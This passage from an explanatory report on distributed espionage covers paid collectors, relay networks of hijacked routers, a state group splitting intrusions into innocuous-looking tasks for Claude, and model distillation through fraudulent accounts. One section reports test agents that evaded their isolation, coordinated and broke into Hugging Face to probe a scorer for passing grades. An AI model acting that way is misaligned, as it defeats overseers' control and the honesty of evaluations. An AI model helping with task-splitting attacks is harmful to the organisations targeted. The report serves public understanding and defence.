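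Schuurman told Yaffa that an operation costing Russia a few thousand euros can occupy investigators in several countries for months. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. Some suspected attacks turn out to be accidents. Paulina Piasecka, a Polish specialist in such threats, was sure that Russia had set fire to three electricity transformers in 2025, until she read reports that blamed a heat wave.

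"Trash fishing" therefore describes the recruits fairly but is a poor guide to how useful the method is. People hired this way will hardly ever obtain a document from a safe, but they can photograph a railway or an airfield, and a handler can ask several of them for the same picture. How much Russia has gained is unknown, because the public record contains far more about the recruits than about what Moscow did with their photographs.

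European governments could make the method less effective by comparing cases more often. *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, points out that one office investigates a warehouse fire as arson while another treats the surveillance of a base as espionage. Each decision is sensible, but together they can hide a single campaign. Borders add to the problem. Before he photographed the Latvian airbase, the man with the doodled aeroplane had sprayed graffiti outside a NATO cybersecurity centre in Estonia. Estonian police could have treated that as vandalism, and only someone with the files from both countries could have seen that he was moving on to more serious tasks.

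## Paid surveys and consultants as collectors

A recruit who takes orders from a stranger on Telegram has much more reason to be suspicious than someone hired by an established company with an app, a contract and a privacy policy. Businesses already pay large numbers of people to observe shops, answer surveys and explain their industries, often without telling them who will read the results. A coordinator who buys information this way may not need to recruit anyone, and the collectors may not be breaking any law.

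### Premise and its military customers

Premise Data, a San Francisco company that launched in 2013, pays smartphone users for small tasks such as photographing a shop, counting cash machines or reporting the price of food. In 2019 it claimed to have 600,000 contributors in 43 countries. About half its clients were private businesses. In June 2021 Byron Tau reported in the Wall Street Journal that Premise had also received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017. Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day* reproduces much of his article.

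Tau described a pitch that Premise prepared in 2019 for an American special operations task force in Afghanistan. It proposed using the app to measure whether American information campaigns were working, to map places such as mosques, banks and internet cafes, and to covertly monitor phone masts and Wi-Fi signals across 100 square kilometres. The tasks had to be designed to "safeguard true intent", which meant that contributors would not necessarily know they were working for a government.

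Another company document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops or electricity lines, which would get contributors to move around while Premise gathered background data. The client might want only the signal readings, which can help an army track devices or jam communications. In that case, even an attentive contributor could not guess the purpose from the task. These documents show what Premise offered to do, but they are weaker evidence of what the military bought.

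Users in Afghanistan told Tau that the app gave them about five tasks a day and typically paid about 25 cents for each. One user turned down several tasks to find and photograph Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had repeatedly attacked. He thought the work might be spying but could not check, because the app did not name the client.

Maury Blackman, Premise's chief executive, said that gathering this kind of data was not intelligence work because anyone with a phone could get it. This defence is weak because anyone beside a Belgian railway could see the trains, yet the people who watched them for the British were still spying. Premise also pointed out that it warned users in its privacy policy that some clients might be governments, but such a general warning does not help a user decide whether to accept a particular task.

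Contributors can run into danger even when the purpose is harmless. In 2019 Premise paid Ukrainians to photograph fields around Odessa and Kyiv, and armed soldiers chased one of them away because the field was next to a military checkpoint. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which relays a later Wall Street Journal report, says the pictures were for Descartes Labs, a contractor working with Pentagon research money. The company wanted to know whether its satellite software could tell barley from wheat. Premise deleted the task once it heard about the checkpoint.

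### The accusation in Ukraine

Just after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian military leader claimed that Russia was using the Premise app to collect data about targets, NBC Bay Area reported. Social media users shared screenshots of tasks, written in Russian, that offered small sums for photographs. Premise called the claim "unequivocally false" and suspended its work in Ukraine.

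Premise (2022) gave a fuller reply on 1 March. It said the tasks had begun months before the invasion and collected information on road closures, health facilities and food supplies for humanitarian customers. It also said that its own employees created and vetted every task, and that only customers with a contract could request one. The company said it had traced every current task to a paying customer or to its own data gathering, and that American law enforcement had investigated and found nothing. According to Premise, Google restored the app to its store the same day, and work in Ukraine was due to resume on 2 March.

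The denial is credible. A screenshot shows that somebody wants a photograph of a building, but only the company's records could show which customer ordered it. But Premise also said it was certain that nobody affiliated with Russia had ever received its data. Its records cannot prove that, because they do not show where a photograph goes after delivery. The records were also private, so Ukrainians had to take the company's word for what they contained. Premise's reply did not mention the Pentagon-funded photographs of 2019.

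### Capvision and the revised Chinese law

An expert network arranges paid phone calls for clients, often investors, who want to learn about an industry from someone who works in it. Capvision, which has headquarters in Shanghai and New York, was the largest such firm in China. On 8 May 2023 Chinese state television announced that security officers had raided the firm's offices in several cities.

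The broadcasts, translated in The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*, accused foreign organisations of using Chinese consultancies to obtain secrets about the armed forces, the defence industry, the economy and finance. Capvision had more than 300,000 experts in its network, thousands of them in defence. According to the police, it sought out influential people in policy research, energy, medicine and other important fields, and hid its clients' identities from them.

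Han, one of two experts described in the reports, was a senior researcher at a large state-owned enterprise, in a classified post that barred him from outside work. During his third consultation, a client asked about a product's costs and profits, and he refused to answer because these were trade secrets. A Capvision employee then called and offered to double his fee. He went on to give more than a hundred consultations, over 60 percent of them for overseas clients, although he had told the firm he would not advise foreigners. He also downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for passing on three state secrets and other material.

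The other expert, Lei, had worked for a defence company. In July 2020 Capvision told him that a client wanted to use a different conference platform, without Capvision staff. The client asked how many of a certain military aircraft China had. Lei answered, partly to show off, and the authorities say he disclosed six state secrets.

In both cases, the authorities accused a single insider of handing over items that were already secret, so neither case shows anyone assembling a secret from harmless parts. The broadcasts also said that more than 100 overseas companies had sent Capvision over 2,000 payments between 2017 and 2020, worth more than $70 million. The average payment, about $35,000, would buy about 35 hours of calls at the rate of just over $1,000 an hour that a former client gave Gan and Liu in *‘Everybody is worried’*. Foreign investors doing ordinary research could easily have produced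 the same total. The evidence is also one-sided, because Han and Lei told their stories on television run by the state that was punishing them. Capvision did not contest the charges in public and promised to help regulate the industry.

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, shortly before the broadcasts. The old definition of espionage covered state secrets and intelligence, while the new one, according to Gan and Liu, extends to any "documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests". The former client dated the raids to late 2022, before the revision, so the revision did not cause them. The law firm Linklaters notes that official reports cited Capvision's failure to take precautions against espionage under the 2014 law as the basis for the action.

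Foreign businesses objected that China was turning normal research into a crime. The authorities had also questioned staff at the consultancy Bain, closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, which investigates companies for prospective partners and investors, and detained five Mintz employees. Eric Zheng, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, asked the authorities to say more clearly which areas companies could investigate. Ji Feng, a commentator quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* (2023), thought the raids were meant to frighten ordinary people and give Beijing a bargaining chip.

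The objection applies much more strongly to the law than to Han's conviction. Many countries would prosecute an official in a classified post who sold state secrets. But almost anything about a large economy could relate to national interests, and an analyst cannot know before a phone call whether the answers will do so. Like the mosaic theory, the revised wording sets no clear limit on what it could cover. Gan and Liu's source said that information in China had already "kind of frozen up".

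### Consultancies that exist only on paper

Capvision was a real company that may have had some bad clients, but Western governments also accuse Chinese intelligence of inventing companies. According to a Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026, reported in LBC's *Chinese spies targeting UK government and military staff on job websites*, officers or their associates advertise for a defence or foreign policy analyst on a site such as LinkedIn or Upwork. They search the applicants' CVs for people with useful access, interview the best by video and ask for a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's foreign relations. Then they press for "non-public" information on behalf of unnamed clients. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

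The first report may contain only what a newspaper reader could have written. Like the sticker jobs in Lublin, it probably tests whether the recruit delivers. It also gets the recruit used to writing for a client he cannot identify, so agreeing to the later request for something confidential is a smaller step.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has published several figures for such approaches, but they are hard to compare. HSToday reported MI5's estimate that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over five years. In a UK government news story, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, referred to over 10,000 disguised approaches, a count of messages rather than people. Slashdot's *20,000 Britons Approached By Chinese Agents On LinkedIn, Says MI5 Head* reproduces his October 2023 remarks that there had been more than 20,000 initial approaches.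 The activity may have doubled, or MI5 may have become better at finding it. None of these figures shows how many people replied or disclosed anything.

On 18 November 2025 MI5 warned Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles, in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. According to *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, which quotes the alert, headhunters living in China made the first contact and then passed promising targets to an officer of the Ministry of State Security, who posed as a manager or client. MI5 said the ministry offered "large financial incentives for seemingly low-level information". Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told the Commons that China "will gather individual pieces of information to build a wider picture" (Hansard, *China Espionage*, 2025). This resembles the "grains of sand" model, except that an officer assigns the work. *Chinese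 spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (Hui, 2025) reports that the Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication".

It is unclear how far the two profiles were fake. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* describes them as "believed to be legitimate headhunters" who worked for Chinese intelligence. But Qiu's page contained what looked like AI-generated pictures, and she had left the words "suggested hashtags" in her posts. This doesn't rule out that she was a real recruiter, who could have used AI carelessly and taken on an intelligence service as a client.

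The approaches were often clumsy. James Price, a former Conservative adviser, got a message that began "Hi James, glad to friend you" and ignored it. Luke de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators concerned about China, estimated that the senders write to tens of thousands of people and are satisfied if one or two respond.

Researchers have found similar firms in the United States. On 6 February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass dismissals, an advertisement on Craigslist's Washington jobs board offered work to "Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, traced it to a supposed consultancy in Singapore and then to a wider network of websites (FDD, 2025). The companies seemed to be in different countries, but The Japan Times (2025) reported that some used the same server or overlapping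 websites. An applicant to one of them had no reason to look for these links. The links show that the companies were connected, but not that an intelligence service ran them, and FDD calls the operation only "likely" Chinese intelligence.

FDD later found a second group of sites, some dating back to 2021. One firm in the group advertised a remote policy analyst job at upwards of $8,500 a month, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). American counterintelligence officials list disproportionately high pay as a warning sign (NCSC, 2025), but that pay, about $100,000 a year, would not surprise many experienced analysts in Washington.

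Exposure does not always stop these firms, which can set up a new name and website for very little money. FDD (2026) reports that people working for one of them, Nimbus Hub, allegedly kept seeking sensitive information after researchers exposed its website and OpenAI confirmed that its operators used AI models to help with targeting.

### What each collector knew

| | Premise | Capvision | Fake consultancies |
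|---|---|---|---|
| What the collector knew | The task, but not the customer | The questions, but often not the client | The questions, and a false story about the client |
| What was lawful | Usually the whole task, if local law allowed the photographs | General advice about an industry, but not state secrets | Reports from public sources, but not protected information |
| Who could see the whole | Premise staff, for every task | Capvision, though police say managers rarely looked | The officers behind the firm, and in part the job sites and outside researchers |

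A real company makes a convincing intermediary, but it keeps contracts, invoices and a list of clients. Premise could search its records within days of the accusation, and Chinese officers could seize Capvision's. An intelligence service that invents its own consultancy avoids leaving such records with an outsider, but it has to build websites and profiles that somebody can link to one another.

Capvision had the file, but according to the police nobody used it for this purpose. A legal department was supposed to review clients' questions, but an employee said project managers usually decided for themselves, and those managers earned money from the calls they approved.

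### Whether unwitting collection is espionage

One view is that collection by people who don't know its purpose must count as espionage, because the harm to the target does not depend on what the collector believed. A count of aircraft is just as useful to a foreign air force if the person who supplied it thought he was helping an investor. Coordinators also often keep collectors ignorant on purpose, as in the pitch to "safeguard true intent". If only knowing collectors counted, a coordinator could avoid the label by hiding the purpose from all of them.

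The other answer is that espionage is something a person chooses to do. An Afghan who photographs cash machines for 25 cents has not betrayed anybody, and he would be punished for somebody else's deception. Punishing him would hardly deter the coordinator, who can find another contributor the same day. A wide definition of espionage also covers people who aren't working for an intelligence service, as foreign companies feared it would in China.

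These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the operation and the second is about the individual. A government can treat covert signal mapping as espionage, expel its organisers and warn the public without treating each contributor as a spy. People who had good reason to be suspicious but carried on are harder to judge. Han learned by chance that his regular clients were foreign. A civil servant who gets $1,000 from an unnamed client for "non-public" information should at least wonder why.

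British law already takes roughly this approach. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence by accepting a benefit from a foreign intelligence service if they knew where it came from or, given what else they knew, ought reasonably to have known. That seems a fair test for a government adviser with security training. It would be much harsher on a contributor in Kabul, who had only the wording of the task to judge by. The one who refused to photograph the mosques was guessing, and gave up a day's phone money by refusing.

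## Intrusions spread over many machines and AI sessions

The owner of a hijacked home router does not know that an intelligence service is sending traffic through it, so he cannot refuse to take part the way a Premise contributor in Kabul could turn down a task that looked like spying. State hackers use thousands of such routers to make one operator look like many unrelated households. In 2025 one group also spread its intrusions over many sessions of an AI model.

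### How a relay network works

Every connection on the internet comes from an IP address, a number that tells other machines where to send their replies. A hacker who connects directly to a ministry's network leaves his own address, or that of a server he has rented, in its records. A relay network routes his connection through other machines. Security researchers often call it an operational relay box (ORB) network, and governments call it a covert network. It consists mostly of hijacked home and office routers, web cameras and similar devices, usually with some rented servers.

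*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), a joint advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and 15 agencies in nine other countries, describes how these networks are usually laid out. The operator connects to an entry point, typically a rented server. The network passes the traffic through several hijacked devices and out through a last one, usually in the same region as the target. The target then sees a connection from a nearby home broadband line, perhaps with the same provider its own staff use.

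A router used in this way collects nothing itself. It does the job of a Belgian courier, carrying what somebody else has gathered and hiding where it goes. Operators use these networks at every stage of an intrusion, from looking for weak points to taking out the stolen data. They also use them for ordinary browsing, so that nobody can tell who is reading about a future victim. (Resellers of access to AI models hide their customers behind proxies in a similar way.)

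The NCSC believes that most China-linked hacking groups now use relay networks, and that several groups may share one. Google's security company Mandiant had described the same trend in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *ORBs* reports that Mandiant found that contractors in China ran the networks and seemed to compete on how quickly they could replace the devices in them. Several Chinese groups used one network, Spacehop, which had many devices in Europe, the Middle East and the United States, where those groups had targets.

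A contractor is a useful intermediary, but it is not always separate from the hackers. The Chinese company Integrity Technology Group managed Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The FBI concluded that the company was also responsible for intrusions that researchers had attributed to the hacking group Flax Typhoon.

### Why lists of bad addresses go stale

Published reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on a University of Melbourne website, explains that another organisation can look for the same traces and infer that it was a victim of the same campaign. Many defenders also block the listed addresses.

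Relay networks make such lists much less useful for blocking. Mandiant found that an address could belong to a network for as little as 31 days. In CyberScoop's *Chinese-linked hacking units increasingly use ‘ORBs’ to obfuscate espionage, researchers say*, the Mandiant analyst Michael Raggi gives the example of a network with 200,000 to 300,000 addresses that replaces them every 60 to 90 days. At a steady rate, that is about 2,200 to 5,000 new addresses a day. After a month, between a third and a half of the addresses on a complete list would have left the network, and the list would be missing as many new ones.

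A criminal network called SocksEscort had similar turnover across a much longer period. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* reports that the network infected 369,000 devices in about 16 years but had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026. A list of every device it had ever used would have been about 98 percent obsolete by then. Blocking the obsolete entries also does some harm, because many are the home connections of people who have done nothing wrong.

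An address also no longer identifies a particular group. Several groups may use the same exit, and some networks also carry legitimate customers' web browsing. A defender who recognises the network must still identify the intruder from their tools and methods.

Old addresses are still worth publishing because a company can search its past records for addresses that a network was using at the time. Agencies from 13 countries published such addresses in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025).

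The hackers in that advisory, whose activity partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, did not seem to depend on a shared network. They used rented servers and hijacked routers that investigators could not connect to any publicly known network. They broke into telephone and internet companies, and intruders also took data from hotels and transport firms. The agencies warned that this data could let Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements around the world, but the advisory gives no example of China having done this. Each hotel register or call record shows only part of a target's activity, so someone would have to combine them. In 2013 Hannas and colleagues had doubted that Chinese offices put their pieces together.

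### What defenders track instead

Mandiant advised defenders to track the relay network the way they track hacking groups. Its addresses change quickly, but the contractor's habits probably change more slowly. He may prefer certain models of router, rent servers in a recognisable way, or leave the same ports (numbered channels for network traffic) open on every device.

The NCSC gives similar advice to the organisations most at risk. It suggests comparing the digital certificates on devices and the short "banners" that they send when another machine connects. Analysts can also use records of which addresses have exchanged traffic to work backwards from one known device to others. All these features are common traces, which exist because one contractor set up thousands of devices in the same way. (Deciding how many shared features amount to good evidence is a statistical problem, and it also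 arises with coordinated accounts.)

Few organisations have the staff for this kind of tracking. The advisory asks the rest to learn what normal connections to their own networks look like. Suppose a hospital's staff always log in from hospital laptops, each with its own certificate. A login from a home broadband line by a machine with no certificate is then suspicious, even if the address is not on any list. The hospital can also require a second proof of identity, or accept remote logins only from approved addresses.

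The defender can then reject any address he has no reason to expect, without knowing whether it is bad. This works well for staff logins but poorly for a public website, which has to accept strangers. The NCSC also suggests accepting connections only from certain places. That seems weaker by itself, because the last device in a relay network is usually near the target.

### Seizing platforms and repairing routers

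Governments also try to shut the networks down. On 26 August 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that the authorities had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, with a court's permission (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). The department said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the platforms against critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks. Ahmed writes in *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers* (2026) that a group called QTFY had used hijacked devices to hide attacks on American government agencies.

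Seizing a domain can lock hackers out of a platform, but it does not by itself repair anyone's router. The NCSC notes that the people who run relay networks add new devices as owners patch or replace old ones. Many of the routers are so old that their makers no longer issue security updates. Their owners probably have not noticed the problem, and would have to buy new routers to fix it.

Russia's GRU broke into home and office routers and changed the setting that tells them where to look up internet addresses. When certain people tried to reach a service such as Microsoft Outlook, the GRU could send them to an imitation and capture their passwords, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. In April 2026 the FBI announced that it had repaired hacked routers itself.

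These routers were collectors, because each one gathered information about the people who used it. By December 2025 the campaign had hit more than 18,000 of them in about 120 countries. The GRU did not need to know beforehand which routers mattered, because it first took them over indiscriminately and then used software to pick out the traffic that interested it.

With a court's permission, the FBI sent commands to the affected routers in the United States and restored their proper settings. It had tested the commands and said they did not disrupt the routers or collect the content of users' communications. It did not notify the owners beforehand. That is an uncomfortable power for a police force to have over thousands of private devices. But most owners would never have found the problem themselves, and the GRU would have kept collecting passwords.

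### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

A relay network hides an operator's location, but someone still has to carry out the intrusion. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, detected a group that had given much of this work to Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

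The operators chose the targets and built a system that ran several copies of Claude at once and collected their results. The system divided each intrusion into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. They decided, for example, whether to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes.

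The full report applies the 80 to 90 percent figure to tactical work and bases it on the number and pace of requests, whereas the summary applies it to the whole campaign. The narrower claim is more believable. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the system was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without the system. That comparison is probably more informative than the percentage, though it is also only an estimate.

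Anthropic also had to correct the summary the day after publishing it. It had originally written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks in 2025.

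Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its detection software and began developing ways to investigate large distributed operations. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

Dividing the work into small tasks protected the operation only while nobody compared them. All of Claude's tasks ran on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could compare them once it started looking. But it could see only how the group used Claude, so it could not tell whether the group also used other AI models or fully trace what happened to the stolen data. It did find signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks.

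Klein attributed the campaign to China for several reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese hackers, and its targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence on their own, because they are easy to imitate and other countries share the time zone, but the holiday is somewhat better evidence. Klein said he had more evidence that he could not disclose.

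Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American model whose maker was likely to notice them. She suggested they wanted publicity. That is possible, but they may also have thought Claude was the best tool available.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it gave defenders nothing they could act on, and that existing defences could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks the AI had really speeded up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. The report includes estimates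 for some of this, but not the records needed to check them.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. That probably helped them protect themselves, but everyone else still had to take Anthropic's word for the attribution and for how much the AI had done. Ukrainians had been in the same position in 2022, when Premise cited its private records.

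Publishing the addresses might not have blocked many new attacks, because they would soon have gone out of date, but it would have been more useful to organisations that wanted to search their old records for the same intruders. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. The misuse of its product was embarrassing, but a story about how much Claude could do was also a kind of advertisement, and the report recommends using AI for defence. These are reasons to treat the 80 to 90 percent as the company's own estimate, but not good reasons to doubt that the campaign took place.

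### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. No state had ordered the break-in, and it was not espionage in the usual sense, but it is relevant here because so many agents took part.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

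The agents were supposed to break into test software, but some of the tasks were impossible. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many were looking for a way to get a passing score on a task they could not complete.

La Dame Blanche had recruited about 1,100 people by the end of the First World War. Slightly more AI agents came together in five days, and nobody had to find, persuade or pay them. The comparison is too favorable to the agents, because OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of them for the test, and most never joined. Still, a coordinator who can run more copies of a program avoids recruitment, the slowest part of building a human network.

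The agents also left far more evidence than a human network would. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the activity. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do.

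## Copying AI models through thousands of accounts

Every answer from an AI model shows a little of what the model can do. A company that collects millions of answers can train its own model to respond in much the same way, a method researchers call distillation. American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing this through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. In such a campaign, the accounts gather the intelligence, their prompts determine what is gathered, and the company combines the answers by training a model on them.

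### How one model learns from another

The developer sends a large set of questions to a strong "teacher" model and stores the answers. It then trains a weaker "student" model to give those answers a higher probability. In the simplest form, training adjusts the student's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(answer | question)

N is the number of stored exchanges, and P is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. A high-probability answer adds almost nothing to the loss and an improbable one adds a lot, so training changes the student most where the two models differ. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on questions that nobody asked the teacher.

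A transcript of the teacher's reasoning is more useful than the answer alone because it shows how the model divided up a problem and corrected its mistakes. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling such transcripts the most valuable data for this purpose. A teacher can also score the student's work in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. A developer without a good way to score attempts can therefore use a stronger model to do it.

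Much distillation is done openly. AI companies distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen further.

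Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student still needs a lot of computing power. (Someone who stole the teacher's weights would have the model itself.)

Whether a campaign is unauthorised depends on how the developer gets the answers and what it does with them. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Anthropic also does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Chinese developer that opens accounts under false names to train a rival model therefore breaks several conditions.

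Whether the copying is also a crime is less clear. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and suggests that the fraudulent accounts may give prosecutors a more direct case under the law against unauthorised computer access.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a campaign larger than the three companies' campaigns combined. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, covers both disclosures.

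| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

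DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also asked for alternative versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders that would be safe under Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

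Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Such a large, quick shift across supposedly separate accounts suggests that one coordinator changed their instructions, although honest customers also try new models.

Other American companies had similar complaints. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain its models' outputs for distillation and had used third-party routers to hide their origin and get around its access restrictions. Just Security adds that Google had documented attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini, and that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service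 in 2024. These accounts support Anthropic's description of the method, though all three companies also compete with the Chinese developers.

### What an average account hides

The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June 2026, and made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, which is as many questions as a programmer can easily ask an AI model in a morning. Together, the accounts made about 640,000 exchanges a day, or more than seven every second.

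Perhaps few accounts came close to the average of 26 exchanges a day. If 1,000 of the accounts did 80 percent of the work, they would have averaged about 512 exchanges a day each, and the other 24,000 about five. A limit of 200 a day would then affect the accounts behind 80 percent of the traffic, but it would affect none of the traffic if every account made 26. Bans also distort the average. An account that made 1,150 exchanges but was banned after nine days made almost 130 a day while it was open.

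Even if Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means 900, they averaged almost 3,800 exchanges each, more than five times the average across the three February campaigns. Moonshot seems to have relied on variety rather than a very large number of accounts. Anthropic says its mix of account types and access routes made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

### What gave the campaigns away

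In one prompt that Anthropic presents as typical, the user tells Claude to be an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers might write something similar, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain innocently.

The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronised pattern. Anthropic thinks the operators were spreading the load to get more answers and avoid detection. Such patterns link accounts to one another but do not necessarily identify who is behind them, since a reseller's accounts may share a payment method whoever its customers are.

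Anthropic named the companies mainly on the basis of request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it used metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If the metadata is as described, it is strong evidence, because a reseller's ordinary customers would have no reason to leave details of Moonshot's senior staff in their requests. But Anthropic's post includes none of it, so outsiders cannot check the match.

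### Transfer stations and other people's questions

Many requests reach American models through transfer stations, proxy services that resell access and hide who the user is. The AI company sees only the station's accounts. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

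A transfer station therefore sells access to AI models and can also hide customers who are distilling them. Some customers may only want coding help from a model they cannot buy in China, and SCSP warns that using such a relay does not prove that every customer is distilling. An AI company that finds a station can reasonably close the station's accounts because they break the rules on access, but it needs other evidence to accuse a particular developer of copying its model.

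The operator of a station could also keep its customers' conversations and sell the logs. A developer that bought them would not need to send any prompts to the American company itself, because its collectors would be ordinary people asking real questions. The logs would therefore lack the repetitive prompts that exposed the February campaigns. However, the developer could not choose the questions and would have to search the logs for useful ones. It is unclear how often anyone sells such logs.

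The evidence for a related arrangement is better. The Tribune reports that, according to Anthropic, some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models were passed on to Claude, including a request linked to the Chinese army to analyze surveillance camera footage. If Moonshot kept Claude's answers for training, its customers were unknowingly collecting training data for it, much as Premise's contributors did not know who wanted their photographs.

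After a seven-month investigation with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American firms were also helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

### The September advisory

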